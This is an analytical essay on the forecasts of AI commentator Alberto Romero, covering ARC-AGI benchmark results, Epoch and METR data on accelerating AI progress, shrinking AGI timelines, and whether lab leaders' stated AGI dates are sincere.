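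Romero predicted that GPT-5 would raise the ceiling of what models could do but barely raise the floor. He expected it to still invent too many facts, agents to remain unreliable, and ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 to remain unsolved. Ten days after the release, he wrote in The Algorithmic Bridge that nearly the opposite had happened. He found that GPT-5 had a higher floor, since it made things up less and gave more people access to reasoning, but "hardly a higher ceiling". He attributed this to OpenAI wanting a cheap product for its 700 million weekly users.

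He then used GPT-5 to argue against the people he called scale maximalists, asking how many chips AGI would need if such "dumb models" needed millions. He answered the objection that GPT-5 was smaller and better by quoting the computer scientist Grady Booch: "Or maybe you have the wrong architecture." But Romero himself believed that OpenAI had made GPT-5 smaller than its predecessors to save money. If so, GPT-5 is a poor test of what a larger model could do.

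### How ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 fell

The forecast about the puzzles held for GPT-5, and for a while afterward ARC-AGI-3 still seemed out of reach. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Romero (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called this both scandalously bad and scandalously good, since people reliably score above 90% but no general-purpose model had come close to 7.8% before. He remarked that if one extended the line "the way the AI guys like to do", models would master the test by the end of the year.

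GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under ARC Prize's standard conditions and 99.9% under conditions adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the standard conditions and 100% under the adapted ones. It also scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize figures for GPT-6.2 Astra that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

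The two setups differ mainly in memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. In the standard setup, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. In the adapted setup, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off, so extra test-time compute could raise the score only slightly.

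In July, Romero already thought that reaching 50% would take better scaffolding (the software around the model) rather than greater intelligence, because GPT-5.6 usually worked out how a game functioned but then failed to carry out a long plan. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* soon supported him, reporting that the same model scored three times as high once it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Chollet accepted such general-purpose settings as fair, provided that nobody had developed them for the benchmark and every customer could use them. That seems reasonable, because human players remember their own reasoning without writing it down.

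Astra also did well on the measure that should matter most to Chollet, how much experience a system needs in order to learn. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines.

Even so, Romero's test for AGI has not been met. He wrote in July that "there is no AGI until ARC-AGI, in all its versions, is saturated", and perhaps not even then. A fourth version is due in early 2027. ARC Prize is cautious too, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. But nobody can fully meet Romero's condition as long as someone can design another version, and each version that AI systems saturate makes the test less persuasive as evidence that they lack something basic.

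### Is a ceiling visible?

A single test stops measuring progress once models score 100% on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index is more useful for spotting a slowdown because it combines many benchmarks into one scale with no fixed maximum. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Epoch AI (November 2026) reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The two models were released 67 days apart, and the trend would have added about two and a half points in that time.

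The benchmark trend line is getting steeper, when it should be starting to flatten if language models were approaching the ceiling Romero predicted in December 2024. This counts against a ceiling near the present level, but it cannot rule out a higher one or show progress in abilities that no benchmark measures.

The rise also doesn't show that scaling alone was responsible. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the speed-up to a few months when companies increased test-time compute, used more reinforcement learning and taught models to write out their reasoning. One of its four measures, based on a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Isolating the effect of scale would require increasing computing power while keeping the data, training methods and test setup the same, but companies change all of these between releases.

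In *GPT-6 Astra: A new generation of intelligence*, OpenAI attributes Astra to its bets on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. A reaction published by Science Media Centre España calls Astra "neurosymbolic", a mix of neural networks and symbolic reasoning, "rather than a pure LLM". Astra invents compact algebraic notation to keep track of ARC-AGI-3 games, but a language model can write symbols without a separate symbolic component. If every successful addition stops a system from counting as a language model, the claim that language models are not enough becomes true by definition.

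### What Romero thought was missing in 2026

Romero gave his clearest account of what language models lack in *The Month AI Conquered Math* (August 2026). He accepted that AI was "genuinely entering superhuman territory" in mathematics, after models had settled a series of old conjectures within weeks. But he thought they still lacked abduction, the ability to come up with a hypothesis or theory for others to test. In his view, solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would not make an AI the equal of Riemann, who had to think of it first. He was persuaded by a DeepMind researcher's argument that language models are "structurally incapable" of abduction and need world models, which are internal representations of how reality works.

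Earlier in the same essay, however, he had attributed AI's success in mathematics to the ease of checking answers, and said that AI fails at other work only because "it doesn't have the right data yet". The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because companies could address a data problem by training the same kind of model on new material, while a structural problem would require a different kind of model. Romero acknowledged in a footnote that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist who now works at OpenAI, regards the distinction between solving problems and building theories as moving the goalposts.

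He has been less doubtful about the speed of AI progress. In April 2026, in *Why You Can't Trust Anthropic Anymore*, he wrote that launches kept coming faster, "to an unknown degree" because models were helping to build their successors. METR (November 2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, later supported this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. In August, Romero expected AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis "next year", but the proof came in November. A footnote in his essay had warned that predictions about self-improving AI always fall short.

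By September, Romero's focus had shifted to how soon AI would transform the world. In *GPT-6 Astra: Too Good*, he agreed with Chollet that Astra was a step change, but argued that it would not transform the world soon because "the world moves at the speed of meat". People need years to reorganize their work around a new tool, however capable it is. This limit would remain even if scaling produced AGI. The limit is weakest inside the AI companies, where, by Romero's account, the models already help build the next ones.

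## Whether AI leaders believe their own timelines

For years, AI company leaders have predicted when AGI and superintelligence will arrive. Romero gave Altman the benefit of the doubt on one such prediction in 2024, but less than a year later he accused much of the industry of not believing its own claims.

In September 2024, Altman wrote in his essay "The Intelligence Age" that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days (!)", though it could take longer. Romero replied in The Algorithmic Bridge that this only sounded crazy. Four thousand days is more than ten years, and OpenAI had previously said that AI might exceed expert skill in most domains within a decade. The prediction also covers a wide range of dates. Two thousand days after the essay is March 2030, four thousand days is September 2035, and "it may take longer" allows any later date.

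Romero agreed with Altman that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had worked and had improved predictably with scale. He objected to Altman's praise of its precision at a time when tricking the latest model was "an international sport". He saw the promise that AI companies would solve the remaining problems as Altman's usual overhype.

Romero doubted skeptics' claim that the essay was a pitch to investors, because OpenAI already had more investors than it needed. It was reportedly closing a round of $5 billion to $7 billion and asking each investor for at least $250 million, and Anthropic was trying to pick up some of the surplus interest. That is a good reason to think Altman didn't write the essay to fill that round, but he may still have had money in mind, since he had supercomputers and power plants to pay for later. A pitch can also be sincere, because someone who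 really expected superintelligence within ten years would want to raise a lot of money.

### The argument from changing jobs

By July 2025, Meta and OpenAI were fighting over researchers, and Romero thought the fight gave the industry away. His argument in *I'm Losing All Trust in the AI Industry* has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI leaders say that AGI is one to five years away.
2. People who believed this would not change labs, whatever a rival offered them.
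3. Top researchers keep changing labs.
4. So the dates are wishes, not beliefs.

He cited dates from Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and considered these three the cautious ones. "AI 2027", a widely read scenario, predicted 2027. More than 1,500 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus predicted May 2031.

He defended the second premise by arguing that nobody jumps ship in the middle of a conquest unless all the ships will arrive together, which he thought unlikely, or none will arrive. He concluded that no lab was close to AGI. He made an exception for Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and had refused to sell it even for $32 billion.

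Romero also allowed that the people he was accusing might be "carelessly unintrospective" rather than dishonest, meaning that they think they are telling the truth and never compare their words with their actions. This is a big concession, because people can sincerely hold a belief they have never examined, even if they act against it, just as many smokers believe that smoking kills.

A simpler problem with the argument is that the people who gave dates are mostly not the people who changed jobs. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis gave the dates, and all three were still running their companies. The people changing jobs were researchers, and their moves could be evidence of their own beliefs but are poor evidence of Altman's.

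Someone who believes AGI is near might still change labs. Romero's metaphor leaves out the sailor who changes ships because he thinks another will land first. A researcher who expects AGI in three years has a strong reason to care which lab builds it, and might move to get more computing power or influence, or to join a lab that seemed safer. Pay could also matter more to a believer, because someone who expects AI to be doing their job by 2030 may have only a few years left to earn a fortune.

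Sutskever's own company, SSI, lost a co-founder to Meta. Dwarkesh Patel asked him about it in the November 2025 podcast *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever said that he had turned down Meta's offer to buy SSI, but his co-founder "in some sense said yes" and got a lot of ready money. He added that nobody else from SSI had followed. Sutskever had an obvious interest in playing down the departure, since Patel had just suggested that people don't leave a company that is making breakthroughs. But if he is right about the motive, the move is weak evidence about timelines, because ready money appeals to people whether or not they believe the timelines.

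How much a move should change our minds depends on how often each group moves, and Romero gives no figures. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that half of 100 researchers believe in short timelines, and that 20% of the believers and 40% of the doubters change labs in a given year. Ten believers and twenty doubters leave, so a third of those who move are believers:

P(believes | moves) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.33

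Seeing someone move should therefore lower our credence that they believe their own timeline from 50% to 33%. That is real evidence, but it is far too weak to show that their stated date is only a wish. To get the credence below 5%, doubters would have to move about twenty times as often as believers. A bidding war weakens the evidence further, because huge offers tempt everyone. If such offers raised the rate of moving to 60% for believers and 80% for doubters, a move would lower the credence only to 43%.

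People kept moving between AI labs in 2026. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists co-founders of OpenAI and xAI among Anthropic's new staff by July. If people change labs just as readily while progress is speeding up, their moves are poor evidence of how close the labs are to AGI.

### Sutskever, Karpathy and the machine god

In December 2025, Romero drew another conclusion from people's careers in *Why Industry Leaders Are Betting on Mutually Exclusive Futures*. He compared Sutskever with Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI. Both men expect superintelligence eventually, and Romero considers both geniuses. Yet in the summer of 2024, Sutskever founded a company to build superintelligence, while Karpathy founded Eureka Labs to combine AI with education. Romero summed up the two projects as "AI will be your god" and "AI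 will be your tutor", and thought each made the other pointless because nobody would bother to build an AI tutor if a godlike AI was coming.

Romero considered the obvious reply that the two men were working on different timescales, Karpathy on the years before superintelligence and Sutskever on superintelligence itself. He thought this would make sense if they worked for one institution dividing up its resources, but he ruled it out because they were independent. In his view, Karpathy would never have started Eureka Labs if he had been confident that superintelligence would arrive within about a decade.

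The remaining explanation was that the two believed different things. Romero assumed that they were about equally intelligent and well informed, and that there is a truth about where AI is heading. He argued that if they had even glimpsed it, their similar training would have led them to similar conclusions. Since they disagreed, he inferred that they were "clueless sailors in darkness".

Romero had held this view for at least two years. In *Do You Want Artificial General Intelligence?*, from November 2023, he wrote that no one knew what AGI was or when it would arrive. His main complaint there was that experts endlessly debated how and when AGI would come but never asked whether the world wanted it. He thought most people either didn't want it or didn't care, and had no say anyway. In the essay on Sutskever and Karpathy, he gives an argument for his earlier claim that no one knows, which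 he had previously only asserted.

The argument doesn't work, because when two people make incompatible predictions, one of them may still be right. If one doctor diagnoses flu and an equally good doctor diagnoses malaria, the patient has reason to be unsure, but it doesn't follow that both doctors are guessing. The disagreement does justify Romero's own uncertainty, since he can't tell which expert to trust.

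He also dismissed the timescale explanation too quickly. People can divide up work without a common employer, just by noticing that others are already doing a job. Karpathy gave almost exactly this reason in October 2025, when Patel asked him in *AGI is still a decade away* why he wasn't doing AI research. He said he could help at a frontier lab but didn't know that he would "uniquely improve it". His big fear was that AI would leave humanity on the sidelines, as in the film WALL-E, and he thought he could do more about that through education.

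Karpathy didn't accept that AGI would make teaching pointless, either. He expected people to study after AGI because it is enjoyable and good for them, just as they now go to the gym even though machines do the heavy physical work. He told Patel that current models were nowhere near good enough to match the woman who had taught him Korean, so he was making a more conventional course before trying to build an AI tutor.

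Karpathy's and Sutskever's forecasts were more alike than their projects. Karpathy thought it would take about a decade to make AI agents that a company would employ like interns, because existing agents still couldn't learn continually or use a computer well. He admitted that he based the number on intuition and 15 years of watching other people's predictions fail. A month later, Sutskever gave "5 to 20" years for a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman. Karpathy's decade falls within that range, though the milestones differ a little. Both interviews came out before Romero's essay, so he could have checked whether the two men had different projects because they expected different timelines.

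Sutskever also hedged. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence without releasing products along the way, he answered "Maybe". He said he might change the plan if timelines turned out to be long, and that he had come to think it valuable for the public to see powerful AI early.

He agreed with Romero on one point, telling Patel that today's methods would go some distance and then peter out, and that nobody yet knew how to build the kind of system he had in mind. This admission from an expert is much better evidence of the experts' ignorance than the contrast between two startups. But an expert can know that a problem is unsolved and still have some idea of when it will be solved, and a range of 5 to 20 years does rule out next year.

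The contrast did not last long. In March 2026, Karpathy let an AI agent modify the training code of a small language model unsupervised for two days. According to Fortune (2026), it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. In May he joined Anthropic to start a team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research. He said that the next few years at the frontier would be "especially formative" and that he would return to education "in time", according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

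If starting Eureka Labs showed that Karpathy didn't expect superintelligence soon, then leaving it for Anthropic should show that he now does. It may, but he could also have moved because the research had become more interesting or because he now had something unique to contribute. It is hard to infer people's timelines from their career moves, whether they are joining an AI lab or leaving one. Still, his remark about the next few years does suggest that urgency can be a reason to change jobs, a possibility Romero had ruled out in July 2025.

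Sutskever's SSI had raised $3 billion when he spoke to Patel and $7 billion by August 2026. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first product might be close. A product release would fit his "Maybe" better than the idea that he is preparing only for the arrival of a god.

### Faster progress and shorter forecasts

In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR spent 11 weeks on the question, with access to internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

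The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR's team found most informative, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

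Five days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", shortened its forecasts. It had been shortening them slowly all year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would choose over all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group said its timelines had hardly changed.

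Then Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

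The new forecast relies heavily on METR's result, so it does not independently confirm it. The group calculated that, if METR was right, AI's help alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. If the true figure is nearer the bottom of METR's range, there is much less reason for the sudden change.

Even so, the evidence counts against Romero's claim in July 2025 that no lab was close to AGI. The timeline of one to five years that he attributed to the executives, which runs until July 2030, looks more plausible now than it did then, but it may still be wrong. An AI that is superb at AI research could fail at things an ordinary adult finds easy, in which case it would not meet Romero's requirement for AGI.

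### Being sincere and being right

*Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) listed several predictions that were current in October 2025. Elon Musk predicted AGI that year or the next. Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and Altman predicted that it would surpass any human in any specialty by 2030. Even if we learn which predictions were right, we won't know from that which ones were sincere. An executive might sincerely believe in a date that turns out to be wrong, or invent one to please investors and be right by luck.

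While still outside the labs, Karpathy gave some support to Romero's suspicion. He told Patel that many of the very fast timelines he saw online were "honestly just fundraising", or attempts to turn attention into money. But he also said very reputable people had kept getting AI predictions wrong throughout his career, which sounds more like honest error than deceit.

Statements are better evidence than job changes when getting them wrong has serious consequences. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and misleading investors in a securities filing can lead to lawsuits. Anthropic said in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, as Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained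 pace from before AI contributed much to the research. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Rapid progress also helps to sell shares, so the conflict of interest that bothers Romero remains. But Anthropic seems to have been cautious in reporting its own progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July, and that its August report had understated the acceleration. A company might have reasons to understate, since crossing a safety threshold invites scrutiny. Still, the review's findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies exaggerate their progress whenever they can. They concern only one company in 2026, though, and don't show what Altman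 or Hassabis believed when Romero accused their industry a year earlier.
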